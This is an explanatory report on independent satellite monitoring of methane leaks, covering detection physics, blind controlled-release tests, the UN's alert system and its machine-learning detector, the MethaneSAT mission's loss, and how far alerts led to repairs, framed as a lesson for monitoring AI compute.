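# Independent satellite monitoring of methane: whether it changed what emitters and governments do, and what follows for monitoring AI compute

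## Methane leaks, the organisations that watch for them, and what counts as a change in behaviour

Methane is the main component of natural gas and the second-largest contributor to global warming, after carbon dioxide. It escapes from oil and gas equipment, coal mines, landfills, livestock and rice fields. Since about 2020, a few nonprofits and companies and one United Nations programme have used satellites to find the largest releases and tell the people who could stop them. These organisations don't need permission from the owners of the wells and pipelines, because the satellites pass overhead. It is fairly clear that satellites can find big leaks, but much less clear how often anyone fixes a leak because a satellite found it.

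That second question interests people who work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that might control how companies and states develop artificial intelligence. Many of their proposals depend on knowing who has how much AI compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they perform. Outsiders generally have no right to enter those data centres. Outsiders cannot enter methane emitters' sites either, but they have watched that industry long enough for there to be a record of what emitters and governments did afterwards.

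### Why methane matters and where the big leaks are

Tonne for tonne, methane is around 80 times as powerful as carbon dioxide over 20 years, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press release. The International Energy Agency's annual survey, *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026), reports that methane stays in the air for about 12 years on average, compared with centuries for carbon dioxide, and accounts for nearly 30% of the rise in global temperature since the Industrial Revolution. If methane decays at a constant rate, about 19% of any release (e^(−20/12)) is still there after 20 years. Cutting methane therefore slows warming within years, to a greater degree than cutting carbon dioxide does.

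Farming is the largest human source of methane. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions facility by facility, attributes 42% of human-caused methane in 2025 to agriculture, 40% to fossil fuel operations and 15% to waste. The IEA puts the fossil fuel share lower, at around 35%, and the gap suggests how rough these totals are. Satellite monitors have nevertheless concentrated on fossil fuels. Cattle and rice paddies release methane thinly over large areas, whereas a broken pipeline releases it at a single point that has an owner. Repairs can also pay for themselves. The IEA estimates that oil, gas and coal operations emit 124 million tonnes a year and could avoid more than 35 million at no net cost, because the captured gas would be worth more than the work costs.

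About 80% of the methane from oil and gas comes from upstream operations, meaning wells, gathering pipelines and processing plants. Some is released deliberately, from tanks designed to vent to the air and from pipelines that crews empty before working on them. The rest comes from worn valves and seals, corroded pipes, and flares. A flare is a stack that burns unwanted gas, which turns most of the methane into carbon dioxide, but if the flame goes out, the stack releases raw methane. *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025), a report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), describes several cases of flares going out, including in Argentina, where gas containing too much carbon dioxide kept putting burners out, and in Libya, where wind was the cause.

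Failures like these help explain why a few sources release so much. Most equipment works most of the time and leaks little, but an unlit flare or a split pipeline can release a well's entire flow into the air. Discussing low-producing wells, the IEA cites a study in which surveyors detected no emissions at 55–60% of the production sites they visited, while the top 10% of emitting sources accounted for about 90% of the methane.

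That ratio does not carry over to the leaks that satellites find. US rules define a super-emitter as a single source that releases at least 100 kg of methane per hour. Most events in the UN's alert system are far bigger. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide for governments, reports that a quarter of them exceed 5,000 kg per hour, a rate that would release about 44,000 tonnes in a year. Yet the guide estimates that the very large oil and gas leaks satellites detected in 2024 released nearly 5 million tonnes in total, or about 6% of the roughly 80 million tonnes that the IEA attributes to oil and gas annually. Super-emitters' true share must be higher, because satellites detect leaks poorly offshore, in mountains, over snow and under cloud. Even so, if an alert programme stopped every leak it now detects, most of the industry's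 methane emissions would continue.

### Who is watching

A subsidiary of the Environmental Defense Fund, a US nonprofit, owned the MethaneSAT satellite. The government of New Zealand and philanthropies such as the Bezos Earth Fund helped fund it. MethaneSAT was an area flux mapper, which measures total methane over a wide region but rarely distinguishes emissions from individual facilities. It covered major onshore oil and gas basins in 16 countries before it failed about a year after launch. Its data are free to researchers, governments and companies.

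Carbon Mapper, a California nonprofit funded mainly by philanthropy, works with the satellite company Planet and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Their satellite Tanager-1 is a point-source imager, meaning its pixels are fine enough to trace a plume, the extra methane downwind of a source, to one facility. Carbon Mapper's *Tanager-1* (2026) reports about 14,400 methane plumes published in just under two years. Since August 2025, the nonprofit has also sent rapid notices to regulators and operators in parts of the United States.

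Kayrros is a Paris company founded in 2016. It analyses images from public satellites, including the European Sentinel missions, and sells the results to energy companies, traders, investors and governments. Newspapers and scientific journals have also published some of its findings on very large leaks.

Climate TRACE is a coalition of nonprofits, universities and technology companies. Its founders include former US vice-president Al Gore, and Google's charitable arm was among its early funders. It publishes a free public inventory of greenhouse gas emissions from individual facilities around the world. Many of the figures are proxy estimates, which analysts infer from something observable that tracks emissions, such as heat or steam. Climate TRACE mainly provides these estimates, rather than alerts to the owners of leaking pipes.

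The Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) is part of UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory. It began as a pilot in January 2023 and became operational that December, according to UNEP's *MARS frequently asked questions*. Its analysts use data from 35 satellites operated by others, send free notices of large plumes to governments and to companies in UNEP's voluntary reporting partnership, and publish the detections 30 days later. If a government has named a focal point, an official who receives the notices, MARS writes to that person. Otherwise it writes to the country's permanent representative to UNEP and relies on that diplomat to pass the notice on. UNEP lists the observatory's donors as four national governments (Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan), the European Commission, and three philanthropic bodies (the Global Methane Hub, Google.org and the Bezos Earth Fund).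 Bloomberg Philanthropies added its support in June 2026.

The five overlap a good deal. MARS keeps MethaneSAT's archive, and in June 2026 Carbon Mapper announced that Tanager data would go into MARS as well. The same leak can therefore appear in several organisations' tallies, and adding the tallies would count it more than once. Most of the published success figures also come from the monitors themselves, who have donors to satisfy. That doesn't discredit documented repairs, but it makes it worth checking what each organisation counts as a repair.

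### The steps from a plume to a policy

Several things have to happen before a methane plume leads to a change in behaviour, and a monitoring programme can do well at some of them and badly at others.

1. Detection: an instrument records a plume and analysts accept it as real. At MARS, software scans the images and at least two experts then review each candidate.
2. Attribution: analysts link the plume to a facility, and the facility to an operator. MARS uses imagery and ownership databases for this, and the IEA guide advises officials to confirm the operator, because the name may be wrong.
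3. Notification: someone tells the government or the operator. MARS usually does so between one and seven days after detection.
4. Response: the government or operator sends back information about the event.
5. Repair: the operator stops or reduces the release.
6. Verified mitigation: later observations of the site support the reported fix.
7. Change of policy: a government or company alters a rule, a budget or a routine, so that leaks nobody has yet detected become rarer or shorter.

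Response is the step people most often misread, because they treat a reply as a repair. An operator who replies that the release was planned and lawful has responded, but the IEA notes that a response "does not necessarily mean mitigation action was taken". Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, has a headline to the effect that most leaks "go unfixed", but its 13% figure is the share of alerts that received any reply. UNEP made the same mistake in the foreword to its 2025 report, which says that almost 90% of flagged events "still go unaddressed", when UNEP had counted events that received no reply. A crew can mend a valve without anyone in the ministry writing to the UN, so the repair rate could be higher or lower than the response rate.

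Satellite verification is limited because a clean image shows only that the site was releasing less than the satellite's detection limit, the smallest rate it finds reliably, when it passed over. A source that leaks on and off may have been between leaks.

A hypothetical leak shows how some steps can happen without others. A satellite passes over a gas plant on 1 March and records a plume of 3 tonnes per hour. Analysts trace it to an unlit flare, name the right operator, and email the country's focal point on 5 March. The focal point forwards the message to the plant but never replies to the analysts. On 21 March a crew replaces the flare's broken igniter, by which time at least 1,440 tonnes have escaped. Cloud hides the site until May, when the next clear image shows no plume. This case includes detection, attribution, notification and repair, but no response, so an alert log would list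 it as unanswered even though the leak stopped. It also cannot count as verified mitigation, because nobody reported a fix for the May image to support. The company leaves the same type of igniter in eleven other flares, so there is no change of policy either.

### Whether the leak would have stopped anyway

Even if the focal point had replied and MARS had confirmed the repair, we still wouldn't know whether the alert caused it. Staff might have noticed the dead flare on their rounds, or an inspection might have been due that week. This is the counterfactual problem. The effect of an alert is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and we can observe only what happened.

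The problem is serious for methane because many releases are brief. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026), who work on MARS, report in *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* that most detected plumes, judging by the feedback so far, come from permitted, short-lived events such as planned work and emergency releases. They give this as a reason why so few sources count as mitigated. The explanation is fair, but it also means that many plumes would disappear after an alert whether or not anyone read it.

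UNEP's list of mitigation actions "in response to MARS notifications" includes a case from Libya's Zaggut basin, where strong winds blew out a flare on 6 June 2025 and the operator relit it after obtaining safety clearance. The whole event lasted about four hours, and MARS notices normally go out a day or more after detection, so the flare was almost certainly burning again before anyone received one. Elsewhere in the report, UNEP describes its cases as reductions that MARS "facilitated or verified", but only "verified" can apply to Zaggut.

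The effect of the alerts is *a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of alerted leaks that stop within 60 days and *b* is the share of those same leaks that would have stopped in that time without an alert. If 40 of 100 alerted leaks stop and 30 would have stopped anyway, the alerts stopped 10, and crediting them with all 40 overstates their effect fourfold. An analyst can only estimate *b* from similar leaks that nobody reported to the operator. Comparing countries is a poor substitute because, although governments with a focal point answer far more alerts than those without one, governments that name one were probably readier to act in the first place.

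It is easier to credit a repair to an alert when the leak had already lasted a long time. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *UNEP, partners ramp up efforts to address major methane leaks* describes an Algerian leak that had run for decades until a MARS alert led to its repair. Nothing else had prompted a repair in that time, so the alert is a far more plausible cause there than at Zaggut. The evidence is also stronger when the operator had no other way to know about the leak. Yemen's national oil company lacked methane detection equipment, and its crews went to inspect sites after UNEP supplied the coordinates.

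Lists of successes can also undercount changes in behaviour, because they omit operators who repair a leak and tell nobody, or who tighten maintenance because they know that satellites pass overhead. The IEA guide mentions a case in which behaviour changed slightly without any mitigation. A company in the Middle East received a notice during a maintenance job. There was nothing left to repair, but the company wrote guidelines on avoiding such releases and briefed its staff on them.

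The tonnes of methane avoided are also hard to estimate, because they depend on how long each leak would have continued. UNRIC reported in July 2026 that mitigation through MARS had a climate benefit comparable to the annual emissions of almost 24 million cars, and that the sources in question had emitted an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane. At 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of methane, that is equivalent to 96 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 4 tonnes per car, which is about what a car emits in a year. The two figures therefore appear to describe the same quantity, and if so, the car comparison counts methane that had already escaped. The alerts prevented only what those sources would have released afterwards, which could be a great deal for a pipeline that had leaked for decades but is close to nothing for a flare that was out for four hours. Sustainability Online's *Action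 to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reported that by November the count had risen to 46 sources in 13 countries, and the comparison to 26 million cars.

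## How well satellites detect and measure a leak: physics and blind tests

Analysts derived each of those tonnages from a satellite image. They work out how much extra methane was in the air when the satellite passed, then use the wind speed to estimate how fast the source was releasing it, in kilograms per hour. They have become good at finding large leaks under clear skies, but their estimate of any single leak's size is still rough, usually because the wind speed is uncertain.

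### From sunlight to kilograms of methane

Most methane satellites measure sunlight that has passed down through the atmosphere, reflected off the ground and travelled back up to the instrument. On the way, methane absorbs certain wavelengths in the shortwave infrared and leaves neighbouring ones almost untouched. Ground beneath a plume therefore looks slightly darker than expected at methane's wavelengths, and the amount of darkening indicates how much methane the light passed through.

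Physicists describe this with the Beer–Lambert law. In a simplified form it is

*I* = *I*₀ × e^(−*kM*)

where *I* is the brightness that the instrument records, *I*₀ is the brightness it would have recorded without the plume, and *M* is the mass of extra methane above each square metre of ground. The constant *k* combines the length of the light's path with how strongly methane absorbs at that wavelength, which laboratories have measured. Solving for the methane gives *M* = ln(*I*₀/*I*)/*k*.

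Analysts can't measure *I*₀ directly, because nobody can photograph the same ground at the same moment without the plume. They estimate it from clean ground upwind, from a nearby wavelength that methane barely absorbs, or from an image of the same place on another day. One standard method, multi-band multi-pass differencing, compares two wavelength bands on the day in question, then makes the same comparison for a day without a plume. Any darkening left over should come from methane, but damp soil, smoke or a new roof may also cause it. In *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*, Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues (2025) tried this method with a simple cut-off and found that it wrongly flagged 69% of the images that contained no plume.

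Once analysts have the excess methane per square metre for each pixel, they draw a boundary around the plume, multiply each pixel's excess by the pixel's area and add up the results. The total is the integrated mass enhancement, or IME. For example, a plume 1,000 metres long and 200 metres wide covers about 222 30-metre pixels. If the excess averages 2.5 grams per square metre, each pixel has an average of 2.25 kg of extra methane above it, and the IME is 500 kg. The atmosphere normally holds about 11 grams of methane above each square metre, so this plume adds nearly a quarter and would be fairly easy to find.

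### From kilograms to a rate

The 500 kg is only what was in the air at one moment. To get a rate, analysts need to know how long the source took to release it, and they infer that from how fast the wind was carrying the gas away:

*Q* = *U* × IME / *L*

Here *Q* is the emission rate, *U* is the effective wind speed and *L* is the length of the plume. If the wind blows at 2 metres per second, gas takes 500 seconds to travel the plume's 1,000 metres. The source therefore released the 500 kg in the image over the last 500 seconds, at a rate of 1 kg per second, or 3,600 kg per hour.

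Because *Q* is proportional to *U*, any error in the wind speed causes the same percentage error in the estimated emission rate. If the wind was really blowing at 3 metres per second, the source was releasing 5,400 kg per hour, and at 1 metre per second it was releasing 1,800. Analysts rarely have an anemometer at the site, so they usually take the wind from weather models that average over several kilometres, then adjust it to an "effective" speed that allows for turbulence and for the faint edges of the plume outside the boundary. Very light wind makes the estimate even less reliable, because the gas pools around the source instead of trailing away. Strong wind thins the plume until nobody can tell it from the background.

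Errors in the methane mass also matter, but often less than errors in the wind estimate. If the wind estimate is typically off by 40% and the mass by 20%, and the two errors are independent, the combined error in the leak rate is √(0.40² + 0.20²), or about 45%. Measuring the mass perfectly would then reduce the error only to 40%.

### Fine pixels or wide coverage

A better camera helps analysts find smaller leaks, mainly because a plume that fills a small pixel barely changes a large one. The European satellite Sentinel-5P has pixels about 7 km wide. If the 3,600 kg per hour plume crossed one of them from edge to edge, the pixel would contain 3,500 kg of extra methane over 49 square kilometres, or 0.07 grams per square metre, which is less than 1% of the normal amount.

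Small pixels limit what else an instrument can do, because it can collect only so much light in the seconds it spends over a place. Designers can divide that light among small pixels, narrow slices of wavelength, or a wide strip of ground, but using more for one leaves less for the others. CEOS's *Methane Emissions Detection Using Satellites Assessment* (2026), a presentation from the committee through which space agencies coordinate, arranges the main instruments by pixel size and wavelength resolution. Landsat and Sentinel-2, which space agencies built to map land, have pixels of 20 to 30 metres, but their wavelength bands are so broad that light at other wavelengths dilutes the signal from methane's narrow absorption lines. Sentinel-5P separates wavelengths finely and covers the world daily, but its pixels are huge. GHGSat, a Canadian company's fleet, combines small pixels with fine wavelength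 resolution, but each satellite photographs only a small scene chosen in advance.

Area flux mappers such as MethaneSAT give up the finest pixels to measure concentrations across a whole basin precisely enough for analysts to add up many small sources. Monitors often use a wide view to choose which region to examine, then a point-source imager to find the facility. ESA's *Trio of Sentinel satellites map methane super-emitters* (2023) describes researchers combining three satellites in this way.

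Bloomberg's *Scientists Hack Weather Satellite Data to Quantify Methane Leaks* reports that researchers can use the American GOES weather satellites to look for methane every five minutes, though they find only enormous releases. Heath (2026), *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test*, gives a detection limit of 50 to 200 kg per hour for point-source imagers under good conditions. The table compares these with the public satellites. Its figures are approximate, and every detection limit rises in bad conditions.

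| Instrument | Pixel width | How often it can observe a site | Smallest leak in good conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOES | 2 km | Every 5 minutes, over the Americas | Tens of tonnes per hour |
| Sentinel-5P | 7 km | Daily | About 10 tonnes per hour |
| Sentinel-2 and Landsat together | 20–30 m | Every 2 days | 1 tonne per hour or somewhat more |
| GHGSat and Tanager | 25–30 m | When operators point a satellite there | 0.05–0.2 tonnes per hour |

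Revisit time matters because many releases are short. If a satellite passes every two days, a four-hour release like the one at Zaggut has about a 1 in 12 chance of coinciding with a pass. GOES would record 48 images of it, but they would be of little use unless the flare was releasing tens of tonnes per hour. More satellites shorten the revisit time, and Pollution Online's *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact* (2026) reports that a second Tanager reached orbit on 1 October 2026. But two satellites that have to be pointed at their targets cannot observe every gas field in the world every day.

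### Blind tests with known releases

Nobody knows the true rate of an ordinary leak, so analysts check their estimates with controlled-release tests. In these single-blind tests, engineers release methane through a meter while a satellite passes, and the analysts report what they find in the image without knowing the rate or whether any gas was flowing.

A group at Stanford University ran the first such test of satellites, in the desert. Five teams each analysed data from one to five satellites (Sherwin and colleagues, 2023, *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection*). They correctly identified 71% of the releases, which ranged from 0.2 to 7.2 tonnes per hour, and three-quarters of their rate estimates were within 50% of the metered value. The smallest release detected with Sentinel-2 or Landsat 8 was 1.4 tonnes per hour, compared with 0.2 for GHGSat. Each of these is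 a single detection, so it doesn't show that the teams would find a leak of that size every time.

The same university led a much larger test in 2025, and *Nature* published the results on 14 October 2026. Frances Reuland, Adam Brandt and their colleagues timed 481 releases at Casa Grande, Arizona, to the passes of 11 government, nonprofit and commercial satellites. Fifteen teams in nine countries then independently judged whether each image contained a plume and, if so, how large the release was. idw's *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), a German press release, reports that on clear days the teams detected 92–100% of the plumes with sensors built for methane, 62–88% with instruments adapted from other purposes, and 29–37% with general-purpose land imagers, the class that includes Sentinel-2 and Landsat.

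The figure of 92% to 100% for the best sensors is a detection rate, the share of plumes present on clear days that analysts found. It doesn't count false alarms, so a team that reported a plume in every image would score 100%. It is also subject to sampling error. If a satellite made 40 clear passes over a release and its analysts missed none, the true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 93%.

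Most of the teams' estimates of leak size were within 50% of the true rate. The errors largely cancelled on average, so totals over many plumes are more reliable than any single estimate. Newer satellites did not improve much on the earlier test's results, as one would expect if the wind is the main source of error. If a team reports a leak of 120 kg per hour and its estimate could be 50% too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from 80 to 240 kg per hour. The team therefore can't be sure that the source reaches 100 kg per hour, the threshold for a super-emitter under US rules.

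Arizona was also a favourable place for a test. Desert ground is bright and fairly uniform, the sky is often clear, and the teams almost certainly knew where in the image to look. According to Heath, Brandt said the results should give regulators and the public "a lot of confidence". That seems right for large leaks in clear, dry places, but it would be a stretch for a wet forest or a northern winter.

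Other groups are extending the tests. In *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies*, McManemin, Juéry and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial systems, including satellites, drones and continuous monitors, at a site in France run by the oil company TotalEnergies. In Colorado, Day, Levin and Zimmerle describe a rig that can release up to 700 kg per hour. Satellite teams submit their estimates two weeks after a release and only then learn the true rate. The rig is best suited to testing more sensitive instruments than Sentinel-2, with which analysts can't reliably detect even its largest release.

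### The MARS-S2L detection model

General-purpose land imagers did worst in Arizona, yet MARS relies heavily on them because Sentinel-2 and Landsat are free and cover the whole world. To deal with the volume of images, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues, most of whom work on MARS, built MARS-S2L, a machine learning model that picks out the images most likely to contain a plume. It compares each new image with the most similar cloud-free one from the previous three months, accounts for the wind, and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume.

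The team labelled 87,929 images from 1,315 sites by hand and found 5,534 plumes. They used the 43,529 images from 2024, about half the total, for testing, so the reported results come from a model trained on at most 44,400 images. To see how the model would do in new places, they also kept 697 of the test sites out of training. At those sites it found 78% of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of the images that had none. The results at familiar sites were almost the same, which is good evidence that the model did not simply memorise the appearance of particular oil fields.

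Around 70% of the images that the model flagged were false alarms, even though it flagged only 8% of the images without a plume, because plumes are rare. The full 2024 test set contained 1,813 plumes, of which the model found 79%, or about 1,430. It also flagged about 3,340 of the roughly 41,700 images without a plume. Raising the probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.98 reduces the false positive rate from 8% to 1%. By the same arithmetic, only about 28% of flagged images would then be false alarms, but the model would find only 58% of the plumes.

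The MARS team accepts the false alarms because people check every flagged image before anyone sends a notice. The model processes about 50,000 images a month, so an 8% false positive rate would produce about 130 false alarms a day, which five analysts could plausibly check. Without the model, they would have to look at 22 times as many images to find the same 500 plumes.

idw reports that AI-based analyses in the Arizona test produced "79 percent false alarms". This could mean that 79% of the images without a release set off an alarm, which would make the AI nearly useless, or that 79% of the alarms were wrong. In the second case, the AI would be unusable for sending notices automatically but could still be tolerable as a first filter if real plumes were rare. Either reading is a good reason to keep the human reviewers. Developers are also building models for other instruments. *A new deep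 learning model maps global methane emissions from space* (Batchu, 2026) presents a model from Google and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that maps and measures methane in data from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station.

The 78% is the share of visible plumes that the model finds. Experts decided which images contained plumes by looking at satellite images, so leaks too faint for them to notice were never counted, and the share of all real leaks that the model finds must be lower. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues came closer to measuring that share by running the model on images of Stanford's 2021 and 2022 releases, where the true rates were known. It detected every release above 3 tonnes per hour, but only 5 of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes per hour. It raised no false alarms in the six images without a release, but this is weak evidence, because a model with an 8% false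 positive rate would also raise none in six images about 60% of the time.

The MARS-S2L model is good enough at finding the giant leaks that make up most of the UN's alerts, and several repairs have followed notices that began with its detections. But it is more likely than not to miss a leak of 1 tonne per hour on any one pass, even though that is ten times the US threshold for a super-emitter.

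### Where satellites miss leaks

Clouds are the most common obstacle, because they reflect sunlight before it reaches the gas below. If a region is clear one day in three, an instrument that detects 95% of plumes on clear days will detect a given plume on about 32% of its passes.

Water and snow also make methane hard to detect, because both absorb most shortwave infrared light. Even bright snow looks dark to a methane sensor. Over the sea, analysts can use images taken at the angle where the sun glints off the surface. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues had to tune their model separately for offshore sites. At high latitudes, the winter sun is low or absent and snow covers the ground for months. EMIT, which is mounted on the International Space Station, never passes over the gas fields of northern Siberia because the station doesn't travel farther than about 52 degrees from the equator.

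As a result, a map of known super-emitters partly reflects where satellites can see well. MARS-S2L finds more than 80% of visible plumes in Algeria and Turkmenistan, which are mostly desert. Both countries do have very large leaks, but having more detections than a cold, cloudy producer is weak evidence that the cloudy country emits less methane.

Point-source imagers miss small leaks everywhere. MethaneSAT's review of 2025 cites a study, led by scientists at the Environmental Defense Fund, which found that 70% of the methane from onshore oil and gas in the continental United States comes from sources below 100 kg per hour. If so, an imager with a detection limit of 100 kg per hour would miss most of these emissions even with perfect weather and constant coverage. EESI, a Washington policy institute, attributes "up to 60%" of US methane to super-emitters, but the two figures are not directly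 comparable, because EESI's is an upper bound and covers all US methane. For oil and gas, the study's figure is more useful because its cut-off, in kilograms per hour, can be compared with an instrument's detection limit.

### What a clean image proves

Repairs are hard to confirm from space when a source emits intermittently. A tank may vent only when its pressure builds up, and a faulty flare may go out and relight several times a week. If an unrepaired source releases methane half the time, a single cloud-free image has a 50% chance of showing no plume, so one such image is weak evidence of a repair. The chance that five independent cloud-free images all show no plume is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

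More generally, if a source is active for a fraction *f* of the time, the chance that *n* independent images all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a source is active only 10% of the time, five images would all miss it 59% of the time, and it would take 33 images to reduce that chance to the same 3%. At one clear image every four days, collecting 33 would take more than four months.

These figures assume that analysts always find the plume when the source is active. If they find it with probability *r*, the chance that one image is clean rises to 1 − *fr*. If the source is active half the time and the detection rate is 78%, five images would all be clean about 8% of the time, and it would take seven images to bring that chance back down to 3%.

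The images also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Sentinel-2 and Landsat pass over in mid-morning, so they will never record a tank that crews vent at night, no matter how many images they take. An analyst learns little more from five images that show no plume during a ten-day shutdown than from one, because the same shutdown explains all five.

The chance that the leak is still there may not be 3%, because it also depends on how likely a repair was before the images came in. If a fix and no fix were equally likely, five clean images leave about a 3% chance that nobody has repaired the source. If only one such source in ten gets fixed, the chance is about 22%. A report from the operator is therefore very useful. A crew's statement that it replaced a particular valve on a particular day makes a repair much more likely before anyone looks at an image, so fewer clean images are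 needed to support the claim.

Intermittency can also lead to overestimates when someone multiplies the rate in a single image by the 8,760 hours in a year. A source that releases 5,000 kg per hour for half the year emits about 22,000 tonnes, not 44,000. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues more cautiously assumed that each of 2,776 detections that led to notices was a three-hour release, which gave a total of about 56,000 tonnes. Assuming a full day for each would have given eight times as much.

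## Measuring whole regions: MethaneSAT from launch to loss, and what its data changed

Totals added up from individual plumes also leave out every source too faint to show in an image. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) wanted to measure everything an oil field releases, including small leaks. Analysts could already estimate regional totals from Sentinel-5P data, but they usually needed months of cloud-free passes to produce even a coarse map. EDF started the MethaneSAT project in 2018 to map whole basins in much finer detail and release the data for free, because it believed open data would lead to action soonest.

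### Who paid for it

MethaneSAT cost $88 million to build and launch, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, and was the first spacecraft owned by an environmental nonprofit. Philanthropy covered most of the cost. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026), the mission's peer-reviewed study of six regions, names ten funders, including the Bezos Earth Fund and the Ballmer Group, and also lists anonymous donors.

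The New Zealand government joined the MethaneSAT mission in 2019. A later review by its Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, *New Zealand's investment in MethaneSAT* (2025), shows that the government pledged NZ$26 million, later budgeted NZ$32 million and spent about NZ$29 million. Only NZ$6 million of that went towards the satellite, less than 5% of the cost of building and launching it. Most of the rest paid for a mission control centre in Auckland and a research programme on farm methane.

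New Zealand mainly wanted experience in running space missions, while EDF wanted to measure methane from oil and gas. New Zealand's own methane comes largely from livestock, and RNZ (2025), the country's public broadcaster, reported that in September 2025 it was still not known whether the satellite could measure methane from grazing animals spread over open pasture.

### Fifteen months in orbit

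A SpaceX rocket launched MethaneSAT in March 2024, and the New Zealand company Rocket Lab operated it for the first year. The satellite soon had problems. One of its three thrusters repeatedly malfunctioned, according to Corporate Knights' *Requiem for a methane hunter*, and the spacecraft went into safe mode several times, which interrupted its work. *Professor urges probe into $30m MethaneSAT mission* (Rennie, 2026) quotes government briefings from October 2024 that describe "persistent data recorder resets" and extra work for Rocket Lab's staff. Early that month, the MethaneSAT team had told RNZ that there were "no issues with the satellite or its data collection performance". New Zealand's space agency maintains that the team was truthful, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the briefings.

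In March 2025 Blue Canyon Technologies took over operations to work on the faults. The Colorado company had built the satellite's bus, which holds the power supply, computers and thrusters. On 20 June, shortly before the University of Auckland was due to take control, the satellite connected normally with a ground station in Svalbard, but less than an hour later it had stopped communicating.

Operators made nearly 400 attempts to restore contact over 21 days, according to MethaneSAT's report on the failure. Pictures taken from space on 28 June, 4 July and 16 July showed the satellite intact, with no debris nearby, but facing the wrong way. The investigators concluded that a single event had started in, or spread to, either the avionics, which controlled the satellite's orientation and communications, or the electrical power system. They considered three causes most likely: a circuit board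 failure in the avionics, a component failure where the bus connected to other equipment, or a thruster fault that sent a high current into other systems. With no data from after the failure, they could not rank the three, and the root cause remains unknown.

MBIE nevertheless says the public has a "mistaken" impression that the mission's earlier problems led directly to its end. That goes further than the investigation does, because the thrusters had given trouble before and a thruster fault is one of the three leading explanations. The link is unproven, but nobody has ruled it out. MBIE was also reviewing a programme it had managed itself. Richard Easther, a physicist at the University of Auckland, has called for the Auditor-General to investigate.

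### From a map of gas to a regional total

An oil field has thousands of sources whose gas mixes together, so the MethaneSAT team worked backwards from the mixture. Each pass covered a strip 220 to 440 km wide, which the team divided into squares 4 km across. For each measurement, a weather model traced the air back for up to 28 hours to find which squares it had crossed. In simplified form, the methane at one point is

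*z* = *b* + *J*₁*s*₁ + *J*₂*s*₂ + …

where *z* is the measured concentration, *b* is the background, *s*₁ is the emission rate of the first square, and *J*₁ is how much each tonne per hour from that square raises the concentration at that point. Every measurement supplies another equation of this kind. A computer then searches for emission rates that fit all of them, and the spread among the sets that fit gives the uncertainty.

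Measuring emissions from a whole region required a very precise instrument. Suppose an oil field 250 km by 250 km releases 400 tonnes of methane per hour evenly across its area, and the wind blows at 5 metres per second. The air takes about 14 hours to cross the field, so gas released there spends 7 hours above it on average. The air over the field would then hold about 2,800 tonnes of extra methane, or 0.04 grams per square metre, which is only 0.4% of the normal amount. MethaneSAT's measurements, averaged over 2 km squares, had a precision of roughly 0.1% to 0.3%.

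The method gives total methane from all sources. To find the oil and gas share, Williams and colleagues divided each total in proportion to existing inventories and to leaks that Carbon Mapper had repeatedly observed, so they relied partly on the same kind of inventory they were testing. This matters little in the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico, where they attribute 90% of the methane to oil and gas. In California's San Joaquin region they attribute only 24%, which gives 30 tonnes per hour. Another MethaneSAT analysis puts oil and gas emissions in the San Joaquin basin at 18 tonnes per hour. The areas may not match exactly, but the lower figure is about 20% above the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) inventory and the higher one is double it. A Californian producer could therefore reasonably dispute how far emissions exceed the inventory.

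### How far the inventories are out

Official inventories mostly multiply the amount of equipment or activity by a standard emission factor. In February 2026 MethaneSAT published a comparison covering 45 regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Measured emissions were 50% higher overall than in EPA's inventory and EDGAR, a widely used global database. They were three times the inventory estimates in basins where gas supplies at least 20% of the energy produced, but 30% lower than the estimates in basins that produce mainly oil. So the inventories seem to be wrong about where the methane comes from as well as how much there is, and a government that relied on them could send inspectors to the wrong fields.

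That assessment had not been peer reviewed. Rob Jackson, a Stanford earth scientist who was not involved, told Inside Climate News that it agreed with earlier research, but pointed out that it gave a single figure for each basin's intensity without an uncertainty range. The study by Williams and colleagues gives ranges for six regions that account for 11% of the world's onshore production. Its estimate for the Permian, for example, is 408 tonnes per hour, with a 95% range of 303 to 516. The loss rate in the table is methane emissions from oil and gas as a share of the methane in the gas that producers sell.

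| Region | Oil and gas methane, tonnes per hour | Loss rate | Compared with inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permian, US | 408 | 2.6% | 4 times EPA's figure |
| Eagle Ford, mostly US | About 80 | 2.4% | 4 times EPA's figure |
| San Joaquin, US | 30 | 12.1% | 2 times EPA's figure |
| Amu Darya, Uzbekistan | 100 | 3.7% | Similar |
| Amu Darya, Turkmenistan | About 98 | 2.9% | Over 5 times, for methane from all sources |
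| Zagros, Iran and Iraq | About 203 | 18.6% | Broadly similar |

None of the six has a loss rate near 0.2%, the 2030 target that more than 50 oil and gas companies have adopted under the voluntary Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter. But the loss rate can make oil fields look worse, because producers there may sell little gas. The Zagros region emits 0.16 kg of methane per gigajoule of all energy produced, the same as the Permian. A buyer comparing the two regions would reach very different conclusions depending on the measure used.

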